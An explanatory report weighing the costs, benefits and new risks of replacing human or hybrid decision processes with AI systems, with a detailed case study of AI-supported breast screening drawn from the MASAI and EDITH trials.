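# Replacing a Human or Hybrid Process with an AI System: Costs, Benefits and New Risks

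## How to weigh replacing people with an AI system

Organisations have used machines to make decisions for decades. Banks score loan applicants by formula, tax offices pick returns for audit by computer, and chemical plants run on automatic controllers. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data instead of from a programmer, has extended automation to more tasks, and AI systems now read medical scans, sort benefit claims and drive taxis. An organisation that replaces people with an AI system usually hopes to spend less, answer faster and make fewer mistakes. It also risks new kinds of failure, some far larger than any mistake a single employee could make.

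In a *human process*, people do the task without an automated recommendation. In a *hybrid process*, people and an automated system both contribute to each decision, or they divide the cases between them. For example, a doctor may read a scan that a computer has marked, or a benefits office may have software grant the simple claims and staff decide the rest. The benefits office relies on *escalation*, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In an *AI-only process*, the system's output takes effect without a person approving it first, though staff may audit a sample or hear appeals afterwards.

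A *false positive* is acting when one should not have, such as accusing an honest claimant of fraud. A *false negative* is failing to act when one should have, such as missing a tumour. Two processes with the same total error rate can do very different amounts of harm if one mostly misses tumours and the other mostly calls healthy people back for a second scan.

### The old process as it really runs

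The *comparator* is the process that the AI system is judged against. It should be the old process as it actually runs, including its errors, its delays and the people it never serves. In breast screening, for example, if an AI system replaces the second of two radiologists, the comparator is the pair. Testing the system against a single radiologist would not show how the new process compares with the old one.

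Many organisations do not know how well their old process works. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, a governance guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, warn that an organisation which never measures its staff's decisions may not know how good they are. A system with a known error rate of 1.5% can then look worse than staff whose error rate nobody has measured. Some errors also go unnoticed under either process. Bannister and Connolly (2020), in *Administration by algorithm*, point out that employers find out when they hire a poor applicant but never when they reject an outstanding one. An organisation has to look for such errors deliberately, for example by having a second team make a fresh decision on a sample of rejected applications.

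Error statistics for the old process leave out the people it never reached. For someone who would otherwise wait a year or give up, the AI system should be compared with no help, and a system somewhat worse than a good caseworker may still be much better than that. This argument doesn't justify moving people who already get competent decisions onto a worse process.

### Gains, costs and a yearly sum

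The possible gains are lower cost per case, faster answers, access for people who had none, consistent results for people with the same facts, and fewer errors. The costs include building and monitoring the system, handling appeals, and maintaining *fallback capacity*, which is the staff, skill and procedures needed to do the task without the system. The errors may also affect different people than before, leaving those people worse off even when the total number of errors goes down.

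There is little evidence on these costs. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a review that found 1,836 papers on computerised decision support in hospitals between 2010 and 2021. Nine of them dealt with the cost of implementing such a system.

Consistency also has a drawback, because a system that applies a rule wrongly does so in every case where the rule comes up. A hundred caseworkers who occasionally misread the rule will misread it in different ways, and colleagues will catch some of the mistakes. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes many decisions go wrong because they all depend on the same system. Robodebt, in which Australia automated welfare debts without checking the method, is an example.

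A yearly sum can hold most of this:

> yearly net benefit = processing savings + value of errors avoided + value of added access − running costs of oversight − (chance of a common-cause failure × its loss)

In symbols, *B* = *S* + *E* + *A* − *O* − *pL*. *S* is the number of decisions times the fall in cost per decision, and *E* is the number of decisions times the fall in the error rate times the cost of an error. *A* is the number of newly served people times the value of serving one of them. *O* is the cost of monitoring, appeals and fallback capacity, *p* is the yearly chance of a common-cause failure, and *L* is the cost of that failure. The system's cost per decision includes the one-off cost of building the system, spread over the decisions it will make in its lifetime.

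A hypothetical office makes 100,000 decisions a year. Human decisions cost $20 each and are wrong 2% of the time, while the AI system's decisions cost $2 each and are wrong 1.5% of the time. Each error costs $1,000, and overseeing the system costs $600,000 a year. Switching to the system saves $1.8 million a year in processing and $0.5 million through 500 fewer errors, for a net gain of $1.7 million after oversight. The system serves nobody new, so *A* is zero.

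The system might also have a 5% yearly chance of a fault that causes wrong decisions in 40% of a year's cases. That would mean 40,000 errors and a loss of $40 million, so the expected loss is $2.0 million a year, which makes the balance negative. If someone catches the fault within a month, it does about a twelfth of the damage.

| | No fault counted | Fault runs for a year | Fault caught within a month |
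|---|---|---|---|
| Processing savings | $1.8m | $1.8m | $1.8m |
| Errors avoided | $0.5m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Oversight | −$0.6m | −$0.6m | −$0.6m |
| Expected loss from the fault | none | −$2.0m | −$0.17m |
| Balance | $1.7m | −$0.3m | about $1.53m |

The system breaks even at a 4.25% chance of a year-long fault. Cutting its ordinary error rate from 1.5% to 1.0% would add $0.5 million a year, while cutting the time it takes to detect a fault from a year to a month would add more than $1.8 million. With these figures, the office should spend its next dollar on detecting faults sooner, even though vendors advertise accuracy and trials usually measure it.

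Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, reach the same view in general form. They define expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm at the given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. Kill switches, human approval and fast alarms lower the second factor, and they argue that organisations spend too little on reducing it. Their algebra holds only if the chance of failure is the same at every level of automation. They concede that it may not be, because a more automated system may get more testing or meet more unusual cases.

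Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software activated dormant code. The incident shows how little time a fast system leaves people to intervene. They also use it to infer a 98% chance of failure per deployment, dividing the loss by an assumed exposure and an assumed chance of harm. This inference is invalid because their formula gives the average loss over many deployments, and how often such losses occur can't be determined from just one.

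Knight nearly exhausted its capital, and another firm acquired it. An average doesn't show this kind of outcome. The hypothetical office gains $1.7 million in nineteen years out of twenty and loses about $38 million in the twentieth. Even with a positive average, it might not survive the bad year.

### Showing that the system is no worse

The error rates in the sum should ideally come from a trial that compares the system with the old process. Such a trial often aims to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new process is not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed in advance. Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* why this can be acceptable in medicine. A drug that may work slightly less well can still be worth having if it has fewer side effects or an easier dosing schedule. For an AI system, the compensating advantage is usually lower cost or greater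 speed.

The investigators choose the margin, run the trial, compute a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two processes, and check whether its unfavourable end falls within the margin. Suppose staff and the system each decide 1,000 cases, and staff make 20 errors while the system makes 15. The interval then runs from about 1.6 percentage points in the system's favour to about 0.6 points against it. The trial therefore shows that the system is non-inferior if the margin is one point, but not if it is half a point.

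The decision therefore depends heavily on the margin, and we can estimate what the margin would cost. In the invented office, a one-point margin allows 1,000 extra errors a year, which would cost $1 million. If the system were one point worse than staff, the yearly gain before any fault would shrink from $1.7 million to $0.2 million.

Schumi and Wittes also point out that careless work in a non-inferiority trial favours the new product. In their extreme example, a botched randomisation gives both groups the same mixture of old and new treatment, so the groups look alike. Researchers would correctly report no difference in a superiority trial, but would count the same result as success in a non-inferiority trial. An office would get a similar result if its supposedly unaided staff could see the system's answers. With repeated trials, each version may pass as not much worse than the one before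 it, yet after several rounds the current version can be well below the original standard. Schumi and Wittes call this "technocreep" in the case of devices.

A system can be non-inferior to the old process and still be worse. With a margin of 3 points, an interval from 2.7 to 1.5 points worse passes the test, although every value in the interval means the system is worse. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes this as unlikely except in very large studies. Tests of software on stored records are often very large, so both ends of the interval are worth checking.

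### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Trials and pilots often end with no serious incident. If an event has a fixed chance *p* of occurring in each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this equal to 5% and solves for *p*, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) as the largest chance still compatible with the clean record. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* for any *n* above 30 to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero.

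No serious error in 3,000 cases is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, which in the invented office means up to 100 serious errors a year. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 60 of the 3,000 cases came from people with a disability, the upper bound on their serious error rate is 5%. These bounds assume that somebody would have noticed an error, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for harm.

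Common-cause failures are much harder to bound, because the rule applies only to independent cases. Thousands of decisions by one version of one system are not independent with respect to a fault that would affect them all, so the natural unit is closer to a year of operation or a software release. Bounding the yearly chance of such a fault at 5% would take about 60 fault-free years. Ten fault-free years still allow a yearly chance of up to 26%. If the true chance is 5%, an office has a 60% chance of going ten years without seeing the fault, and if it does, it will probably come to regard the system as safe.

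So the value of *p*, which determined whether the balance in the example was positive or negative, comes mostly from judgement. Caetano and colleagues report that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk when they have discretion, as they do here. It seems more honest to calculate the break-even value of *p* and ask whether anyone could rule it out.

A *staged rollout* expands the system's authority in steps, each depending on the results of the last. This limits the harm if the system performs worse than expected. If the system decides only a tenth of 25,000 cases in its first three months, a fault that spoils 40% of its decisions causes 1,000 errors in that time instead of 10,000.

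### The people who remain

Catching a fault within a month usually requires people who can recognise a wrong decision, and keeping the service going afterwards requires people who can do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both abilities. She was writing about process plants and aircraft under conventional automatic control, without machine learning.

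She starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that often includes the hard ones. He must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skill decays without use, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through practice with feedback, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced. He needs to be more skilled than average because something is already wrong when he takes over. The first generation of monitors can draw on what they learned doing the job by hand, but their successors will not have had that practice.

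People are also poor at monitoring. Vigilance studies had shown that even motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that "fail obviously".

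This argument comes from psychology and industrial experience, and some parts of it apply to office work better than others. Taking over without a feel for the current situation is less of a problem for a caseworker, who has hours to respond, than for a pilot, who has seconds. But caseworkers seem just as likely as pilots to lose their skills.

Direct evidence that doctors lose skill by relying on AI is scarce. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found a single study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall, but the fall is still large for such a short time.

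The invented office could keep its staff in practice by having them decide 5,000 cases a year unaided, for about $90,000 extra. Those cases would also keep the estimate of the human error rate up to date, which guards against technocreep. A sudden gap between the staff's results and the system's would reveal many common-cause faults.

Another remedy is to have a person review every decision again, but reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring tasks, where users miss problems that the system fails to flag and also act on its wrong advice. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

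Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult a chatbot. According to the research digest NEJM Clinician, doctors whose chatbot gave deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got error-free advice. Better design can help somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors. Those who saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy, along with the chatbot's benchmark score, did significantly better than those who saw only the recommendations.

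People also rely on AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that participants from both the United States Military Academy and the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Meyer cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. A human reviewer may therefore accept the system's errors, overrule its good decisions, or do both, and only measuring performance on the actual task will show which.

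### Formal models of the choice

Several recent papers treat the choice between people and AI as a problem in cost minimisation or decision theory. They reach different conclusions about whether a mixture of the two is a sensible final arrangement because they start from different assumptions.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) add a penalty for risk to the cost of each worker or system. Transferring a task to the AI system reduces the total exactly when the system's cost plus penalty is below the person's. Total cost in their model is proportional to the share of the task each one does, so the cheapest does the whole task. A task is split only if there is a tie or an outside constraint, such as a minimum human share. They assume that extra capability costs no more in an AI system than extra skill does in a person. They also take risk as given,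 with no way to spend money on monitoring to reduce it, although monitoring decided the matter in the invented office.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite result with a different cost curve. In its model, a firm that adopts AI pays (1 − *δr*) times its old labour cost, plus the cost of the system, where *δ* is the share of the task that AI could technically do and *r* is the share of that part's labour that it actually saves. Raising *r* requires higher accuracy, and each further step in accuracy costs more than the last. Many firms therefore do best to automate only part of the task and leave the rest to people. Using data on 420 computer-vision tasks, Li and colleagues estimate that automation would be cost-effective for about 11% of the labour cost of those tasks if each firm had its own system, and for much more if many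 firms shared one.

The model holds wages and output fixed and includes only labour savings as a benefit. It gives no value to making fewer errors than a human, and it leaves out common-cause failures. But it does show why hybrids persist, which is that the last few points of accuracy can cost more than the people they would replace. Escalating cases to people avoids that cost only if the system can identify the cases it would get wrong. Sending people a random fifth of the cases does not reduce the cost of accuracy.

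*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) deals with how people use advice, which neither of the earlier models does. In its framework, the benefit of showing a person an AI recommendation is the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The error it studies is double counting. For example, a doctor reads a test result, then treats an AI recommendation based on the same result as independent confirmation.

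When the doctor and the system share little evidence, assistance helps even a doctor with this habit, until the system is good enough to do better alone. With more overlap, a weak system makes the doctor's decisions worse. With very high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, and as the system improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the doctor alone to the system alone. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the system alone, so in this model the only reason to let the system decide alone is that people don't get better at using its advice. The model compares the quality of decisions but leaves out their cost and the possibility of common-cause failures.

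Meyer describes it as a fairly consistent finding that a human with an aid does no better than whichever of the two does better alone. Amin and colleagues list exceptions in medical imaging and customer service. An organisation that wants a hybrid process should therefore test it against both the AI system alone and the old process.

### What the sum leaves out

Adding up errors doesn't show who they affect. If the system makes 500 fewer mistakes in total but 300 more among people who read the official language poorly, the total still improves. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a more severe form of the problem, in which several organisations use the same model and all of them reject the same person, so trying elsewhere protects that person much less than it seems to.

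How much this matters is disputed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm across a domain raises the risk of such systematic exclusion, and they find that considerations of people's agency count both for and against using one. An office can at least report errors by group as well as in total, and check whether the people it rejects have alternatives.

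Legal requirements also can't be traded off against savings, however large. Meyer gives four rules for dividing tasks between people and machines, based on what the law requires, who does the task best, what costs least, and what the people involved need and will accept. The legal rule comes first where it applies. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to algorithmic decisions on important aspects of their lives, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

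A duty to give reasons and hear the person affected applies even when the system's decision is right. The budget for appeals covers the staff time, but a hearing also needs someone who can explain the decision. Bannister and Connolly describe how the Houston school district used a private vendor's system to help decide which teachers to promote or dismiss. No district employee could explain the system's determinations, and the vendor refused to let experts examine how it worked.

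## Breast screening: AI in place of a second radiologist

Breast screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are small. Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images (mammograms) and each decides whether to recall her for more tests. A third expert or a meeting settles disagreements. European guidelines recommend double reading because a radiologist working alone misses more cancers.

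Pairs of radiologists overlook cancers too. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when screening with double reading found only about 70% of cancers. Some of the others grew quickly between appointments. But according to estimates in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), 20–30% of the cancers diagnosed between appointments could have been spotted on the previous mammogram.

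Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time for each cancer found, because nearly all the images are normal. In the Swedish trial described below, radiologists working in pairs made about 420 readings for every cancer they found. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, note that double reading effectively doubles the labour while many regions are short of breast radiologists. The UK has 29% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports a forecast that the shortfall will reach 39% by 2029.

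### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

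In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologists were to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. The system flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were to recall the women concerned unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

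A radiologist read every examination, and only radiologists decided which women to recall. The AI system replaced the second reader for about 92% of the women. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the trial's final paper, told the press that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they knew which group it was. The women did not know which group they were in.

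Hernström and colleagues intended the score to bias the radiologists. They wanted them to know that cancer is rare among women with low scores, so that they would raise fewer false alarms, and more common among women with high scores, so that they would miss fewer cancers. This helps only if the scores are right. The radiologists did not simply follow the system's flags, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women it marked as extra high risk. It is harder to tell whether a low score made them less careful. The best check is the number of cancers found later, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

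| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

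Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, but this overstates the time saved if an image takes longer to read with AI scores and marks. They also found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Recalls rose by 83 and cancers found by 76, so false alarms rose by only seven.

### Whether it missed fewer cancers

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last appointment. These cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than the ones screening finds. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers.

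MASAI's non-inferiority margin allowed the interval cancer rate with AI-supported screening to be up to 20% higher than the control group's, or about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion, since the upper limit had to be below 1.20.

That interval also contains 1, the value for no difference, so the trial does not prove that AI support reduces interval cancers. In absolute terms, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the data are compatible with anything from 70 fewer interval cancers to 28 more per 100,000 women screened. The press coverage was less careful. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, and ecancer's article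 says that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* praises AI-supported reading but calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), a difference that would matter a great deal if it were real. But by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, and this is one of several breakdowns that Gommers and colleagues present only descriptively.

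Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, rose significantly (p = 0.031), but only about a third of the increase came from a smaller number of interval cancers, which would suggest that fewer cancers were missed. The other two thirds came from finding more cancers at screening. The calculation divides the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. Because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening, its sensitivity would have been 78.4% even with 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group.

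### Whether the extra cancers were worth finding

After two years, the AI group had 420 cancers in total and the control group 355. Randomisation should have meant that both groups started with about the same number. Chance may account for some of the 65 extra cancers. Others are probably cancers that AI support found early and double reading would have found at a later round. The remainder would be *overdiagnosis*, meaning cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, so treating them does only harm.

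Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could, if both groups are then screened the same way. If AI support only brings diagnoses forward, the control group's total number of diagnoses should catch up with the AI group's, but if it causes overdiagnosis, the AI group's total will stay higher.

Hernström and colleagues answer the worry by looking at the types of cancer found. Low-grade in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, are a leading candidate for overdiagnosis. Each group had only three low-grade cases of the most common kind, ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI group had 12 more high-grade cases, which are likely to become invasive, and nine more intermediate-grade cases, which the researchers concede could add to overdiagnosis. Most of the other extra cancers were invasive, small, and had not reached the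 lymph nodes.

This is more reassuring about the in situ cancers than about the invasive ones. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, a type with a poor prognosis, compared with six in the control group. The extra cancers seem to include some that urgently needed finding as well as others that may not have needed it.

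### How far the result carries

Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that MASAI took place in one country, with one make of X-ray machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The Swedish programme recalls about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. In a Spanish study they cite, radiologists recalled 6.2% of women before AI support and 6.6% with it. Hernström and colleagues also did not record race or ethnicity, although up to 35% of eligible women had an immigrant background. The trial therefore cannot show whether some ethnic groups did worse with AI support than others.

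Even an update to the same software can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which the MASAI trial used, with version 2.1. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. This update would send more cancers to two radiologists, but a different update might send fewer, and the trial's results could not rule that out.

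The results were good enough for many Swedish regions, which have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, favours wide use but wants programmes to choose tested systems and monitor them continuously.

### Three ways to divide the work

MASAI used AI to choose how many people read each image. Another design has one radiologist read every image and uses the AI system as the second reader, with people settling disagreements. A third lets the system clear low-risk images without anyone looking at them. It is the only one of the three with an AI-only process, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

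Hernström and colleagues cite two prospective studies of AI as the second reader, one of 55,581 women in Sweden and one of 15,953 in Hungary. Both used a paired design, in which the same women's images go through both processes. One radiologist plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists did, compared with a 29% gain in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the software, or from MASAI's radiologists seeing the AI's scores and marks while they read.

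British researchers have since tested Google's AI system in a larger study covering 175,000 women, according to IET's *Major UK study shows clinicians and AI working together*. Imperial College London says the system had fewer false positives than human readers and recalled fewer women having their first scan. However, *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that in another part of the study the system recalled more women than the human readers did, even after adjustment. A screening programme would have to check the system's recall rate locally before relying on either result.

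In one part of the same study, covering 50,000 women, AI settled disagreements between readers and performed about as well as human arbitrators. More cases went to arbitration, but the total workload still fell. If a programme used AI both as second reader and as arbitrator, the two steps would depend on similar software, which would make the software's mistakes harder to catch.

Two other approaches use AI as an extra check. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, the system acted as an independent third reader, and images above a fixed risk score went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed them. French researchers tried AI as a safety net for mammograms that radiologists had classified as normal or benign. Neither approach reduces the number of readings by radiologists, so they suit programmes whose main aim is to find more cancers.

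The evidence for letting AI clear images alone comes from stored records. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image. If radiologists had read only the examinations the system rated as high risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. At the detection rate of MASAI's control group, this comes to about 13 missed cancers per 100,000 women. Radiologists with fewer images to read might find some cancers they now overlook, but a study of stored records cannot show whether they would.

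The choice of threshold matters a lot. If a programme had let the version of Transpara used in MASAI clear every exam that scored below 10, nobody would have looked at the images of 12.9% of the women whose cancers screening had found. With the newer version, the figure would have been 6.5%.

The designs also differ in what happens when the software fails. If a fault produced too many high scores, radiologists would notice within days because their queue would grow. Too many low scores would reduce the workload, so staff would be less likely to report a problem. Under MASAI's design, one radiologist would still read the affected women's images, though with a misleading score, which is worse than double reading. If the AI system cleared images alone, nobody would find the cancers it had scored too low until symptoms appeared or the next screening round came.

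Programmes can catch many such faults simply by counting scores. In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so a centre that reads 1,000 examinations a week should see about 72 such scores. A sudden fall to 30 would justify stopping the system the same day. A fault confined to one kind of tumour would hardly change the count, so programmes would still need to follow up interval cancers to find it.

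### What it costs and what it saves

There is little economic evidence on AI in breast screening, despite a lot of interest in the savings. An opinion piece in the New Statesman (2025) argued that the productivity gained by replacing doctors drives the push for AI. But Hernström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that economic analyses of MASAI were under way, and in January 2026 Lång still listed cost-effectiveness as a subject for further study.

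The trial's counts allow a rough calculation with invented prices. AI support saved 0.92 readings per woman, or $9.20 if a reading costs $10. The AI group also had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women, which adds $0.60 per woman if a recall costs $400. That leaves $8.60 per woman to pay for the software and its monitoring.

Treatment costs could easily outweigh this saving. The AI group had 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women after two years. If a third of them were overdiagnosed and treating each one cost $20,000, the unnecessary treatment would cost about $8 per woman, nearly the whole saving. If finding the other two thirds early avoided $10,000 of later treatment each, that would offset the $8. MASAI's results don't yet show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed and how many were found early, and whether AI support saves money depends at least as much on this as on radiologists' time.

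Faster reading may also benefit patients less than it seems to. In the British study, Google's system finished a reading in 17.7 minutes on average, while the first human reader took 2.08 days. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, reported on a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five hospitals, which used AI to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, not a significant difference. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, blamed the steps after the reading, such as CT appointments and clinic slots. Breast screening also has a queue for follow-up tests, and AI-supported screening adds slightly to it.

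### The EDITH trial

The UK is running its own trial before it changes its screening programme. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. It has £10 million of funding and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It started later than planned, as the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had reported in early 2025 that it would start in April and use five AI systems at 30 sites.

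The trial registry's entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets out three arms of equal size:

- Two human experts read the images, as they do now.
- One expert reads the images, and the AI system then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- The AI system goes first. One expert reads the images it rates as low risk and two read those it rates as high risk, and all of them can see the rating.

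People arbitrate any disagreement about whether to recall a woman, and images with a very high AI score always go to arbitration. EDITH will directly compare AI as the second reader with AI that chooses the number of readers, a comparison MASAI could not make. It will not test AI clearing images without a human reader.

The researchers randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so all women screened at a centre on the same day are in the same arm. Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random. If the software can't read a woman's images, for example because she has breast implants, two human readers assess them, but she still counts in the arm she was assigned to. The trial therefore compares whole processes as they would run in practice. Women can opt out, and the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) invites them to explain their objection to the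 researchers. It also warns them that AI may lead to more recalls.

EDITH's two main outcomes are cancers found and recalls. For cancers, it looks for a difference of at least one per 1,000 women, a figure the researchers took from MASAI. For recalls, it tests non-inferiority with a margin of two extra per 1,000. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, so an increase of that size would mean about 4,200 more recalls a year.

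Neither main outcome distinguishes early detection from overdiagnosis. The researchers will do the first analysis before they have counted interval cancers over the three years between British screenings. The government will be under pressure to decide at that point, without the interval-cancer data that MASAI also lacked in 2025. 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports for the Xinhua news agency that the health service will change its screening only if the evidence shows AI-assisted reading to be as safe and effective as current practice. On the strictest reading, that means waiting for the interval-cancer data.

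EDITH may be large enough to settle whether AI support reduces interval cancers. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the double-reading arm would have nearly 390 interval cancers at the Swedish rate. A true reduction of 12% would give a confidence interval for the rate ratio of about 0.76 to 1.02, which just includes no difference. Counting cancers over three years instead of two should add enough cases to narrow the interval, although randomising by clinic day would widen it slightly.

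EDITH will fill several other gaps that MASAI left. The researchers will compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status, record how often the software fails, and calculate what each arm costs the health service. Near the end of the trial, they will run the competing AI systems on its stored images to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine. They also plan a method for monitoring the systems after a national rollout, which will be necessary because vendors will probably have replaced the tested versions by then.

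The Royal College of Radiologists, the profession's body in the UK, supports the trial with reservations. In *RCR response to the DHSC's announcement of funding for EDITH*, the college's president, Katharine Halliday, spoke of AI's potential but also of "major risks", and called expert clinical oversight essential. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the college welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The dates support this warning, since EDITH runs until 2029, the year by which the shortfall is due to reach 39%, and every arm of the trial still needs radiologists.

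### Whether readers lose their skill

A programme that gives up double reading depends more on the remaining radiologist. If working with AI makes that radiologist worse at reading without it, the programme loses some of the benefit and becomes more vulnerable to software failures.

The main evidence is still the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which endoscopists' unaided detection of adenomas fell by about a fifth after AI assistance became routine.

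The study was observational, and there are reasons besides a change in the mix of patients to doubt that the fall shows a loss of skill. No group of endoscopists worked without AI throughout, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed. Once AI was in routine use, the colonoscopies done without it may also have been unusual, for instance because they were simpler cases or were done on busier days. The study also included few endoscopists, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The endoscopists may have kept the skill and just paid less attention on days without the software. That would be just as bad for the patients examined on those days, but easier to reverse.

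A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence for predicting how much other doctors' performance will decline.

MASAI provides little evidence about how using AI affects radiologists' skill. Because of random assignment, its radiologists read without AI in about half their sessions, so they stayed in practice. After a full rollout they would have no such sessions. If working with the AI system had made the radiologists worse at reading without it, the control group would also have done worse, which would have made the system look better by comparison.

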